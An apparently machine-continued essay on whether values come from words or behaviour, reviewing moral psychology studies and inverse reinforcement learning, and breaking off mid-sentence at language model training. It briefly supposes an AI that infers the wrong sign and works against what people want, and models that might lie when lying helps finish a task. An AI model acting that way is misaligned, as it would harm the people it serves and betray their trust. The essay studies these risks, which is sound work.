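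Even if people retrieve rules, the rules needn't consist of words, since the same part of the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex is active when people interpret road signs. Retrieving a rule also doesn't explain why anyone keeps it. Steven Byrnes could say that a woman would feel ashamed to think of herself as someone who would kill an innocent person, so she won't sign a statement that she would. This behavioural reply explains her motive for refusing, but not why one person's rule concerns God and another's concerns animals. People learn that largely from those around them.

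### Moral dilemmas in a foreign language

*Your Morals Depend on Language* (Costa, Foucart and colleagues, 2014) found that people were more willing to sacrifice one man to save five when they read the dilemma in a foreign language. The researchers suggested that a foreign language provokes less emotion, so the thought of killing the man deters people less. If words only carried information to an evaluative system, the language of a moral question shouldn't matter to someone who understands it.

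*The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment* (Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian, 2015) found the effect for pushing a man off a footbridge but not for diverting a trolley. A foreign language weakened people's emotions in both dilemmas, so weaker emotion couldn't easily explain why their judgments changed in only one. In further scenarios, language made a difference when the act broke a social or moral norm. Geipel and colleagues propose that people have less access to their knowledge of norms in a foreign language. If so, people partly store norms with the words in which they learned them, which would give language a larger role.

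But the effect may be too small to support either explanation. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a meta-analysis that found it only in dilemmas involving direct contact with the victim, such as the footbridge case, and even there it fell below the usual threshold for a small effect. *Meanness trumps language* (Flexas, López-Penadés and colleagues, 2023) found no effect in 52 students who answered 16 dilemmas, half in Catalan and half in Spanish. These students were highly proficient and had learned both languages early, so neither explanation predicts much difference between the two languages.

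The behavioural reply works well if a foreign language only dulls emotion, because the person's values stay the same and the description triggers them less strongly. It works less well if Geipel and colleagues are right. In either case, such a small change in answers to imaginary dilemmas is weak evidence about where values come from.

### A class on the ethics of eating meat

Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer tested whether a moral argument can change what people do outside the classroom. In their controlled study, university students bought less meat after a class on the ethics of eating it. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* reports a replication, in which meat fell from 30% to 23% of the students' purchases at campus dining locations. Among purchases of at least $4.99, it fell from 51% to 42%.

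These figures come from what students bought, not what they said. A separate group, Jalil and colleagues, found similar results. But all three studies took place at universities in southern California, and the paper acknowledges that there is little good evidence that university philosophy teaching changes behaviour in any other way.

According to the behavioural reply, most of the students already disliked cruelty to animals, and the class only connected that dislike with what they ate for lunch. Some may also have wanted their classmates' approval. Both explanations are plausible, and the first closely resembles the experiment with the two faces, in which words moved an existing fear to a new object. But the new object matters more here, because a student who used to care about her own dog might now turn down a burger for the sake of cattle she has never seen. The argument extended her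 concern to them.

To tell whether she had gained a new value, we would need to know how long the change lasted and how much of her behavior it affected. If she avoided burgers for a few weeks and then went back to them, the class altered some decision values. If years later she also refused leather shoes and argued with her family about cheap chicken, it would be hard to deny that words had helped give her a lasting new disposition.

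## Whether people's stated values match what they do

If a student who took the class on meat ethics later says she cares about farm animals, a researcher has to decide how far to believe her. Researchers can check verbal reports, like any other measurement, against something measured independently. Psychologists have found that these reports fail in several ways, beginning with people's explanations of their own choices.

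### Explaining a choice

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. Shoppers chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left one. None mentioned position when they explained their choice, and when the researchers asked whether it had mattered, nearly all said it hadn't.

In another experiment, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him act warmly and half saw him act coldly. Most of those who saw the cold version found his looks, mannerisms and accent irritating, and said that these had made them dislike him. But these features were essentially the same in both versions, so the students' dislike of him seems to have made them find the features irritating, rather than the other way round.

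Nisbett and Wilson think people answer such questions by working out what would plausibly cause a choice like theirs. Their best evidence comes from students who read a scene from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Leaving out a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact. Yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact, and students who hadn't read it predicted much the same. If the readers had been remembering their own reactions, they should have been more accurate than the students who were guessing.

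We can't tell from these experiments how often people are wrong about their reasons in daily life, because the researchers mostly chose situations in which they expected mistakes. People should be right when the real cause is easy to notice and seems plausible. Someone can also be wrong about why they did something without being wrong about what they value. The woman selling her car might value honesty but wrongly think it was why she mentioned the gearbox, when she did so because the buyer had brought a mechanic.

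Some of the evidence does concern what people favour. In an experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell, people wrote essays against their own opinions. Those who thought they had chosen to do so moved towards the view they had written, and when asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion. In other studies, experimenters changed what people did without changing what they said about their motives. Nisbett and Wilson could find the correlation between behaviour and reported motives for only five of these studies, and it was close to zero in all five. However, these experiments altered passing states, such as how frightened someone was of a snake, and people may find it easier to report a lasting value.

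### Defending the opposite answer

People can also fail to recognise their own moral opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a nine-point scale. Some people rated general principles, and others rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether governments should monitor email to fight crime and terrorism. Afterwards, the researchers asked them to read some of their answers aloud and explain them.

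The questionnaire was secretly designed to reverse two of people's answers. When they turned back to the first page, a strip of paper had stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing a new set of statements underneath. The ratings were unchanged, but two of the statements people now read aloud were the opposite of the originals. Someone who had strongly agreed that governments should not monitor email now seemed to have strongly agreed that they should.

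People noticed fewer than half of the reversals, even counting suspicions they mentioned only afterwards. Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversed answer. Three raters who didn't know the original answers read transcripts of the explanations. Counting only the raters' unanimous judgements, 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

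Indifference can't fully explain this, because the missed reversals had moved people's answers by an average of 4.4 points. People noticed more often when they had answered more strongly, but they still missed 31% of reversals of the most extreme answers. Those who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no more likely to notice than others.

The same thing happens outside morality. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first experiment of this kind, in which people chose the more attractive of two faces, then were handed the photograph they had rejected and asked to explain their choice. The paper reports that 87% of the swaps went unnoticed at the time. According to Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, explaining a choice they didn't make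 may even lead people to like the rejected option more.

Hall and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that the people in the park had no real opinions on such prominent issues. Another possibility is that many people care about both privacy and safety. The statement about email is about which should take priority, and someone who values both can sincerely argue for either. When the researchers reverse her answer, her verdict on that one conflict changes, but she still holds both values. It would be more surprising if people defended the claim that it is fine to cheat their friends, but the researchers didn't test this.

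### Judgements that outlast their reasons

In 2000, Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy told about 30 students a story about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who have sex once. They use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. An interviewer then argued against the reasons students gave for disapproving. Approval rose only from 20% to 32%. Some students who still disapproved said they knew it was wrong but couldn't explain why. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding and took it as evidence that people judge by intuition and look for reasons afterwards.

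In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) suspected that the students had good reasons but had stopped mentioning them. They asked 24 students how believable it was that the siblings' relationship wouldn't suffer, and the average answer was 25 out of 100. They then interviewed 28 others, of whom 21 disapproved. Fifteen of the 21 agreed at some point that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong, but all 21 still expected the siblings or their family to suffer. Many said they had felt pressed to answer as if no harm could follow.

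In a final study of 53 students, only 14 believed both that the act in the story was harmless and that harmless acts can't be wrong. Four of these 14 had disapproved of the act, and after further interviews only one still disapproved without resolving the contradiction.

McHugh, McGann and colleagues reply in *Reasons or Rationalisations* that agreeing with a reason when someone offers it doesn't show that the judgement rests on it. In their first study, 12 of the 22 people who saw nothing wrong with the siblings' behaviour had endorsed a principle that would condemn it. They therefore excluded only people who had both endorsed a reason and given it in their own words. Of those who remained, 8 of 52 in one study and 9 of 61 in another said that the act was wrong but that they couldn't think of a reason. Under Royzman and colleagues' criteria, the figures would have been 0 of 14 and 2 of 20.

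They also argue that hardly anyone applies the harm principle consistently, because most people who appeal to it don't object to boxing or rugby. This test seems too strict, since someone can accept bruises in boxing and still object to the risk of wrecking a family.

Dumbfounding probably does occur, but much less often than the first study suggested. In *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017) interviewed people about four stories, and participants admitted having no reason for their judgment 17% of the time. In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that about half of their Chinese and Indian participants admitted this for at least one of four stories, but only 11% to 31% did so for any single story. These counts may include people who did not believe the stories.

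The 2023 paper also suggests why this happens. People learn to class some acts as wrong from how they and others treat those acts, and they rarely discuss taboos, so they may never hear the reasons. If that is right, a person's inability to defend a judgement doesn't show that the judgement is innate, because she may have learned it from her culture without learning an argument for it.

### Imagined choices and real ones

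Questionnaires about moral dilemmas usually ask what a person would do, and the answer has no consequences. In 2012, Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues compared such answers with real choices, in which people could keep money or give it up to spare somebody else painful electric shocks. Some people only read a short description of the choice and said how much money they would keep. People who faced the real choice kept much more. When the researchers described the situation in more detail, the imagined choices came closer to the real ones.

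That second result suggests that at least some of the gap came from poor prediction. Someone who reads a one-line description may think only of the victim and forget how much she would like the money, so she could mispredict her own behaviour without lying about her values.

People don't always behave worse than they expect. In 2018, Dries Bostyn, Sybren Sevenhant and Arne Roets showed volunteers two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. A machine was apparently about to shock the five mice unless the volunteer pressed a button to shock the single mouse instead. No mouse was actually shocked. Only 16% of the volunteers didn't press the button, whereas 34% of people who only imagined the scene said they wouldn't. The volunteers' answers to written dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several didn't predict who would press it.

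A single button press is a crude measure, and people may not think about mice as they do about human beings. In a study by Dickinson and Masclet, cited by McHugh and colleagues, responses to written dilemmas did predict what people did in a game with real payoffs where they could destroy money.

### Surveys and everyday behaviour

In 2003, Anat Bardi and Shalom Schwartz tested how well each of Schwartz's ten values predicts ordinary behaviour. They asked people how often they did things that express each value, and in some studies they also asked partners or peers about the person's behaviour. The second source matters because a person who wants to look adventurous can exaggerate both her values and her behaviour.

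Stimulation and tradition were strongly related to the behaviours that express them. Hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction were moderately related to theirs, and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence only weakly. The weak result for benevolence is awkward for anyone interested in moral values, because benevolence includes honesty and loyalty.

Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social norms explain the weak correlation. Nearly everyone helps a friend who is moving house, including people who would rather not, because refusing would look bad. If they are right, the behaviour varies too little for any survey to predict it. The weak correlation would then show that behaviour is limited as evidence of values, because we couldn't tell who cares about the friend by watching who helps.

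Attitudes to particular things may be easier to compare with behaviour than broad values are. In a 2006 meta-analysis of about 4,600 people, Laura Glasman and Dolores Albarracín found an average correlation of about 0.5 between people's attitudes and what they later did. The correlation was higher when the attitudes were stable and came easily to mind. People had formed many of these attitudes during an experiment, so the figure may not hold for a value someone has had since childhood.

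### The conduct of ethicists

If putting values into words were enough to make people act on them, professional ethicists should behave unusually well. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust tested this in a 2014 study. They surveyed 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other subjects about matters such as voting, giving to charity, answering students' emails and keeping in touch with their mothers. They could also check actual behaviour for some of these.

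Ethicists held stricter views on some questions, but they did not behave clearly better than both of the other groups on any question. For example, 60% of ethicists thought it was bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of other professors. Yet 37% of ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of other philosophers and 45% of other professors.

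A single dinner is weak evidence about one professor, but chance differences between dinners should mostly cancel out across almost 200 people. The ethicists' opinions therefore seem to have influenced their meals less than one would expect. A later survey of 417 professors in German-speaking countries also found that ethicists behaved no better on most issues. Vegetarianism was an exception, as ethicists both held stricter views about it and reported acting on them.

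The American ethicists may have meant what they said. Some may have thought eating meat was only slightly bad. Schwitzgebel has since suggested that most people aim to be about as good as those around them, whatever they think morality requires. If he is right, an ethicist who changed her mind about meat but ate with the same colleagues would have little reason to change what she ordered.

### One act and many

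A single act is a poor measure of a lasting disposition, because it also depends on mood, haste and who else is in the room. Averaging over many acts reduces this noise. If any two acts of the same kind have a correlation of r, the reliability of an average over k acts is:

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The correlation we should expect between a survey and the average is then:

observed correlation = correlation of survey with disposition × √reliability

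As an invented example, suppose a survey of honesty correlates 0.6 with people's real disposition to be honest, and r is 0.2. For one act, the reliability is 0.2 and the observed correlation is 0.6 × √0.2, or about 0.27. For an average of 20 acts, the reliability rises to 4 / 4.8, or about 0.83, and the observed correlation rises to about 0.55. The survey measures disposition equally well in both cases, but a researcher who watched only one act would think it much less accurate than it is.

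In 1976, Russell Weigel and Lee Newman measured people's attitudes to the environment, and over the following months gave them chances to sign petitions, pick up litter and recycle. The attitude scores predicted most single acts only modestly, but had a correlation of 0.62 with an index that combined all the acts.

Averages can still mislead. A man who tells the truth nineteen times when little depends on it, but lies whenever £500 is at stake, will have a very good average. To find out how much honesty matters to him, we would have to look at what he does when he has a lot to lose by being honest. Surveys are least informative about these situations, because they seldom ask people what they would give up.

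### Failing to live up to a value

Suppose the woman keeps quiet about the gearbox. She may never have cared about honesty, or she might not have thought of silence as dishonest. She may also care about honesty but have wanted the money more that afternoon. Watson's example of the squash player shows that what motivates a person at a given moment needn't be what she values.

How she reacts afterwards helps to tell these explanations apart. If she regrets the sale, that is some evidence that she values honesty, since a person who didn't would have little to regret. But she may only be afraid that the buyer will complain. If so, her discomfort should end when she hears that he has moved abroad and sold the car for scrap. If it continues, and she sends him part of the money, her behaviour is hard to explain unless honesty matters to her. If she regrets one sale after another but never tries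 to make amends, her regret is much weaker evidence.

What people say about their values may be fallible evidence of a disposition that also affects their behaviour. That would explain why the people in the park who objected to the reversed answers said they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. They treated the written answer as a record that could be wrong. It would also explain why a person's survey answers match what her partner says she does. The claim that values are nothing beyond what people say explains neither fact. If it were true, a person who defended the reversed answer would simply have exchanged one value for another, and the people who objected would have had nothing to check the page against.

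Beren Millidge's view that values are mainly learned concepts doesn't have this problem, because he expects people to act against values they sincerely profess. Steven Byrnes can explain the same thing by pointing out that people get approval for saying they are fair, which is easier than being fair. Both accounts predict a gap between what people say and what they do, so finding one doesn't tell us which account is right. They might differ on what would close it. If the manager who kept the best week of August for himself became fairer even with nobody watching, after learning to see holiday rotas as a question of fairness, that would favour Millidge. If he became fairer only once his staff could see the rota, that would favour Byrnes.

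## Whether values can be inferred from behaviour

If values are dispositions that guide action, an observer who saw enough of a person's actions might be able to work out what she values without asking her. A manager's staff, for example, may ignore what he says about fairness and judge him by how he assigns shifts. An AI system could in principle make the same kind of inference about millions of people.

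One way to infer values from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function and the system learns by trial and error how to get the most reward. This works well for chess, where a win can count as 1 and a loss as −1, but it is much harder to write down a reward for cleaning a table properly. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell instead started with the behaviour and looked for a reward function under which that behaviour was the best available.

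"Reward function" here means the observer's summary of what the behaviour serves, which needn't match any signal in the person's brain. Suppose a woman learned to tell the truth because people approved when she did, and she now does so for its own sake. An observer who inferred a reward for truth-telling would describe her present value fairly well, but would not identify the approval that produced it.

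### Working backwards from a refused slice of cake

The Gradient's *Learning from humans* notes that a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. Suppose a woman at a party refuses a second slice of cake. If every outcome has a reward of zero, all her options are equally good, so refusing counts as the best available choice, and so would eating the whole cake. Ng and Russell's remedy was to prefer a reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible.

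That still assumes she always does what is best for her, and real people are less consistent. The usual remedy is to treat people as noisily rational, so that they choose better options more often but not always. For two options, the formula is:

probability of refusing = exp(b × worth of refusing) / [exp(b × worth of refusing) + exp(b × worth of eating)]

The number b measures how reliably she picks the better option. If refusing is worth 2 and eating is worth 1, she refuses 73% of the time when b is 1 and 95% of the time when b is 3. When b is 0, she chooses at random.

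An observer runs the formula backwards:

b × (worth of refusing − worth of eating) = ln(number of refusals / number of acceptances)

If she refuses nine slices out of ten, the right-hand side is ln 9, or about 2.2. If b is 1, refusing is worth 2.2 more to her than eating. But b could also be 2.2 and the difference only 1. And if b were −1, meaning that she tends to pick the worse option, eating would be worth 2.2 more than refusing. Her choices alone don't rule this out, so the observer assumes that b is positive.

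Economists have long inferred preferences from choices using nearly the same mathematics as inverse reinforcement learning, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They usually attribute the apparent randomness in choices to things the observer can't see, such as how much someone had for lunch, rather than to mistakes. Both fields assume that people are trying to maximise something. The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Its developers fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, hills, safety and scenery. The model improved the quality of the recommended routes by 16–24%.

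A system can learn to act well from people's behaviour without finding out what they want. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) describes an algorithm that performs nearly as well as an expert by the expert's own standards, even though it may never recover those standards. That may be enough for suggesting a route across town, but an AI that has to act on people's values in situations they have never faced would need more.

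### Different values behind the same actions

Even a perfectly rational person who is watched for ever leaves some of the question open. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the theorem behind this. Attach any number to each situation and call it the situation's potential. The following change to the reward function then makes no difference to what a person should do:

new reward = old reward + potential of this situation − discount × expected potential of the next

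Suppose a volunteer takes soup to a shelter each evening. The discount factor is 0.9, and the potential is −1 at the shelter and 0 everywhere else.

| Action | First reward function | Second reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Set out for the shelter | 0 | 0.9 |
| Hand over the soup | 1 | 0 |
| Leave without handing it over | 0 | −1 |

Setting out and then handing over the soup is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under the first function, and 0.9 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.9 under the second. Once she is at the shelter, handing over the soup is worth 1 more than leaving under both. She therefore behaves the same way under either function, but she seems to value feeding people under the first and the walk under the second. An observer can choose between them by convention, for instance by giving one action a reward of zero in every situation, but the observer did not learn that convention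 from her.

The two functions can lead to different choices when the world changes. Suppose she could also go to a concert worth 0.6, and a flood now forces her to turn back from the shelter half the time. Under the first function, setting out for the shelter is worth only 0.45, so she goes to the concert. Under the second, it is still worth 0.9, so she sets out anyway. An observer who saw her choice during the flood could tell which function she had. Experimenters use much the same method when they devalue a rat's food.

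In theory, watching a perfectly rational person in enough different circumstances would remove most of this ambiguity, but watching a person who makes mistakes might not.

### What she wants and how well she pursues it

The best-known result on this problem comes from Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes. An observer who knew exactly what she would do in every possible situation would know far more than anyone could learn by watching her. The observer still could not infer her reward function from this alone, because for any reward function there is some planner that would produce the same behaviour.

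| Explanation of the refused cake | What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Mostly health, but also cake | Fairly sensibly, with lapses |
| Empty | Nothing | She follows a fixed list of responses |
| Literal | To do exactly what she does in each situation | She takes whatever is most rewarding at once |
| Reversed | Illness, and as little pleasure from cake as possible | She reliably does the opposite of what would get her what she wants |

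The last three explanations are implausible, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't rule them out by preferring simpler explanations, as scientists do when several fit the same data. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. The empty and literal explanations need hardly anything beyond a description of her behaviour, so they are about as short as an explanation can be. The reversed explanation is the ordinary one with a minus sign in front of both parts, which adds almost nothing to its length.

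The ordinary explanation of a person's behaviour is probably longer than the empty one, because it has to specify how irrational she is and in what ways. In one experiment the paper cites, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for chocolate and wine, and the effect was larger for chocolate. A full account of a person's planner would have to include thousands of facts like that. This part of the case is a conjecture, since nobody has a precise definition of a reasonable explanation. The proofs also assume a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. But the minus sign problem alone is enough to rule out simplicity as a guide, since an AI that got the sign wrong would work to give people the opposite of what they want.

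People understand one another, and often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as sensible, and that people couldn't have learned these from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, and think that a few of them, combined with enough data, might be all an AI needs to infer human values. The result therefore shows that somebody has to supply the AI with assumptions that can't be checked against behaviour, not that values are unknowable.

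Recent work mostly tries to find out how much a given assumption helps in inferring values from behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out exactly how much ambiguity remains under several popular models of behaviour, and how wrong each model can be before it misleads the observer. It concludes that neither the ambiguity nor the errors in the models will go away completely, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

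*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) looks for a set of possible reward functions instead of a single answer. It assumes a limit on how far each of several imperfect people falls short of the best they could do, and keeps every reward function that respects all the limits. If we assume that the woman never loses more than 0.2 by choosing badly, and she refuses the cake, then eating it can't have been worth more than 0.2 above refusing, which rules out a desperate craving for cake. The method can narrow down the right rewards even if nobody in the group behaves nearly perfectly, as long as together they cover enough of the possibilities. However, the researcher chooses the limits, and one that is too strict could exclude the true reward function.

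### When the refusal is a habit

Even if we consider only sensible explanations, the woman's refusal of the cake is ambiguous. She may dislike cake. She may want it but care more about her health. Or she may refuse out of habit, formed years ago on a diet whose purpose she no longer cares about.

The last possibility is awkward for the noisily rational model, which has no place for habit. If she refuses 95 slices out of 100 from habit, the formula (with b at 1) says that refusing is worth about 2.9 more to her than eating, and the more automatic the habit, the stronger her supposed preference. Repetition alone may be able to build such a habit, as in the experiments on mice turning left or right. We could add a term for it:

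b × (worth of refusing − worth of eating) + strength of habit = ln(number of refusals / number of acceptances)

But we can infer only the total from her refusals. If she refuses nine times out of ten, habit might account for all of the 2.2 and her preferences for none of it.

As with the washing powder, changing the outcome would help show why she refuses. If she accepts a cake that she believes is good for her, she probably refused the other one for health reasons. If she refuses that as well, she may dislike cake or be refusing out of habit. Offering her cake somewhere unfamiliar, such as on a train at breakfast, might distinguish dislike from habit, because a habit depends on the situation that triggers it. An AI that only watched recordings of parties couldn't run these tests and would have to rely on someone happening to offer her a cake she thought was healthy.

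### Learning altruism from a cooking game

Researchers at the University of Washington have tried to infer something closer to a moral value. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) had 300 American adults, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino, play a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. They expected Latino participants to share more, because earlier research had found Latino culture in the United States to be more collectivist.

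Each player had 60 seconds to make onion soup for points. The player's onions were close to the stove, while the chef in the next kitchen had to walk much further for each one. The player could put an onion on a bridge between the kitchens, which helped the other chef but took time. Whenever the other chef walked past the bridge with empty hands, an exclamation mark appeared there as a call for help. Players didn't know that this chef was a computer program.

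In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. The gap was about 0.4 standard deviations, so the groups overlapped a good deal, and it was statistically significant only in that round. Ethnicity may not explain the whole gap, because 78% of the White participants were women, compared with 52% of the Latino participants, and gender also seemed to affect how people played. Experience also mattered. Everyone played in the worse kitchen in the second round, and those whose neighbour gave them onions shared about twice as many in the third round as in the first.

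The researchers trained the AI on 2,958 short recordings from the first round, each running from when a player picked up an onion to when they put it down. In 476 of these, the player gave the onion away. The AI learned a separate reward function for each group. The one from Latino players gave more reward for an onion on the bridge and for the other chef having an onion. It still favoured sharing more strongly in all six new kitchen layouts the researchers tried.

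In a different problem, an AI with a regular income could give money to a poorer one. The AI that had learned from Latino players donated more often than the AI that had learned from White players.

These results depend heavily on the researchers' choice of nine game features that could affect the reward, such as the player's position and the number of onions in the pot. Two of the nine were whether there was an onion on the bridge and whether the other chef had one. So the AI only had to estimate how much these features mattered to each group, not discover that another person's welfare might matter.

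Oliveira and colleagues built in even more by hand for the donation problem. They treated "other agent has onion" as a case of "other agent has the resource" and carried the numbers over. Having the resource oneself was worth 1, and the other agent's having it was worth 0.27 in the Latino version and 0.08 in the White version. They also added a penalty for running out of money. With those numbers, it isn't surprising that the first AI gave more. No people played the donation game, so we don't know whether the AI's choices resemble what either group would do. Oliveira and colleagues say this would be worth testing, and they leave learning general features like "other agent has the resource" from data to future research.

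The study also doesn't show why people shared. A player might have wanted to make an unfair game fairer, or to look generous, or might just have responded to the exclamation mark. All of these would give a positive reward to the other chef having an onion. One way to test for fairness would be to start the other chef 100 points ahead. A player who cared about fairness should then stop sharing, while one who wanted to look generous might continue. Without a test like that, what the AI learned is closer to a habit of sharing in this game than to a value that holds across situations. The study is still useful because it shows that an AI can learn a difference between groups without anyone describing it.

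### Starting with what mammals want

The missing assumptions could come from biology, for example from Panksepp's list of the emotional systems that mammals share. Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018), in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, suggest adding rewards that seem to have developed further in humans, such as belonging to a group, telling stories and giving gifts.

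The cake example shows how this could help. Suppose, with made-up figures, that 90% of people like cake, and that those who like it refuse a second slice 30% of the time, while those who dislike it refuse 90% of the time. The probability that a woman who refuses likes cake is then 0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9), or 75%. An observer who knew nothing about people and sugar, and so started from even odds, would put it at 25%. The biological assumption also makes the empty and reversed explanations very unlikely.

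The assumption is less helpful for honesty and fairness, which are missing from Panksepp's list. Even for cake, the AI can use it to infer only that she probably likes cake, not whether she would want the AI to offer her more or help her resist.

### Looking inside the brain

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example of how an observer might learn more about what someone wants by looking at how she reaches a decision. Alice has a very good hand at poker, Bob is betting confidently, and she stays in. Perhaps she wants money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is in love with Bob, wants to flatter him by losing, and has concluded from his confidence that his hand is better. Both explanations fit her choice, but they give her opposite goals. We could tell which was right if we could see whether her decision depended on the cards or on Bob's confidence.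 We could find this out for a computer program by reading its code, but for a brain we would first have to know which activity represented the cards and which represented Bob's confidence.

Mineault and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, consider how recordings of the brain might reveal what it treats as rewarding. The simplest method rearranges the standard learning rule:

reward = error + current expected value − discount × next expected value

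In the earlier tone example, the error was 0.6, the animal expected 0.4, and nothing further followed, so the reward was 0.6 + 0.4 − 0 = 1. If we can measure the error from dopamine, we might recover the reward without inferring it from behaviour.

The formula also needs the expected values, which are hidden in the brain too. For example, once the volunteer with the soup knows her routine, nothing surprises her, so the error is zero at every step whether she values feeding people or the walk. To tell which, researchers would have to record her while she was still learning or when something changed. They would also need to confirm that they were recording errors about reward, since some dopamine signals reflect unexpected actions or neutral surprises.

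Mineault and colleagues list further difficulties. Rewards come from inside the body, have many components, and change over a lifetime. Many also weaken as a person gets more of them. Water, for example, is less rewarding to someone who is no longer thirsty. Most experiments on reward in humans use simple tasks such as gambling, which reveal little about affection or the wish for recognition. Combining brain recordings with inverse reinforcement learning could reduce the ambiguity of both, but few studies had tried this when they wrote.

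Another approach is to train artificial neural networks on different objectives and compare how closely each resembles the brain. This hasn't distinguished well between objectives. In one study, a network trained to predict the next word and another trained to translate German into English predicted brain activity equally well in people listening to English podcasts. The listeners spoke no German, so a good match doesn't show that the brain has the network's objective.

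Songbirds are the most encouraging case, because researchers can observe a standard learned from another bird producing a reward signal. A young bird memorises an adult tutor's song, then practises it. Its dopamine neurons fire more when a note comes out better than expected, judged against the remembered song, and less when it comes out worse. Something similar may happen when a child judges herself by what her parents taught her, though no one has traced such a circuit in people.

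Even with a complete list of human rewards, we would still have to decide which ones to put in an AI. Mineault and colleagues would leave out those behind aggression and the pursuit of power. That seems sensible, but they couldn't have derived that choice from the brain recordings.

### Asking people what they want

The remaining option is to let people explain their values. LaCroix (2022) argues in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* that an AI can't be reliably aligned with human values unless it can communicate in language with the people it serves.

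The argument comes from the economics of delegation. A homeowner who hires an estate agent wants the best price, while the agent may want a quick sale. If the owner knew everything the agent knew and did, she could write a contract that made him act exactly as she wished, so different aims alone don't make him fail her. He can also fail her when they want the same thing, if he doesn't know how to achieve it. LaCroix concludes that the basic problem is missing information, and that AI alignment has the same structure. More complicated values require a richer means of communication, and only language lets people combine a limited stock of words into any message they need.

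LaCroix considers inverse reinforcement learning as a possible counterexample and rejects it. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, people don't behave optimally, and their behaviour is only a proxy for their values. Learning by observation is also slow, and when the stakes are high, an AI can't wait until it has seen enough examples. LaCroix adds that children's moral judgements develop alongside their language, and that a sense of obligation appears at around age three.

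There is a strong case that language greatly helps one party learn what another values, but a weaker case that it is necessary. The evidence from children is correlational, and children help others from about 14 months, when they can say very little. LaCroix grants that simple signals are enough to align simple values, and doesn't say exactly where language becomes essential. LaCroix also considers a machine that reads values directly from the brain, and replies that thought may itself have a language-like structure. If reading such thoughts counts as linguistic communication, the claim no longer requires anybody to speak, sign or write. The argument is also only about how values are learned from others, so it could be right even if no value depended on words.

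Armstrong and Mindermann's result also applies to language, because what a person would say is part of her behaviour. A full record of her speech is consistent both with her meaning every word and with her wanting the opposite and always lying about it. To learn her values from her words, an observer has to assume that people mostly mean what they say, just as learning them from her actions requires assuming that people mostly pursue what they want.

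Both assumptions are reasonable, and they are more useful together because words and actions tend to mislead in different ways. If the woman at the party says, "No thanks, I'm cutting down on sugar", she rules out other explanations that might have taken dozens of parties to rule out by watching her. But she may only be sparing the feelings of whoever baked the cake. If she takes a brownie ten minutes later, that is probably what she was doing.

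## What language models acquire from text and from trained behaviour

Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude already learn from both words and examples of conduct. Developers train them on far more moral argument than anyone could read, and a model can explain why the woman selling her car should mention the gearbox, so it has the concept of honesty. To find out whether honesty guides what it does, researchers have to test it in situations where lying would help it finish a task.

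Language models are an imperfect test of whether values could come from behaviour alone, because nearly everything developers train them on is text, including the examples of good behaviour.

### Three stages of training

In the first stage of training, a network learns to predict the next word in billions of human texts. Training strengthens the connections that produced a prediction if it was close to the real continuation, and weakens them if it wasn't. The network learns a great deal about honesty this way but doesn't become honest, since by the end it can continue a sermon or a scam letter about equally well.

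In the second stage, developers train the network to reproduce examples of good answers. In the third, it produces its own answers and a grader scores them. The grader may be a person, another model or an automatic check. *From Base Model to Frontier Reasoner*, a university outline of the process, describes a common method for problems with checkable answers. The model answers each problem 16 to 64 times, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and then:

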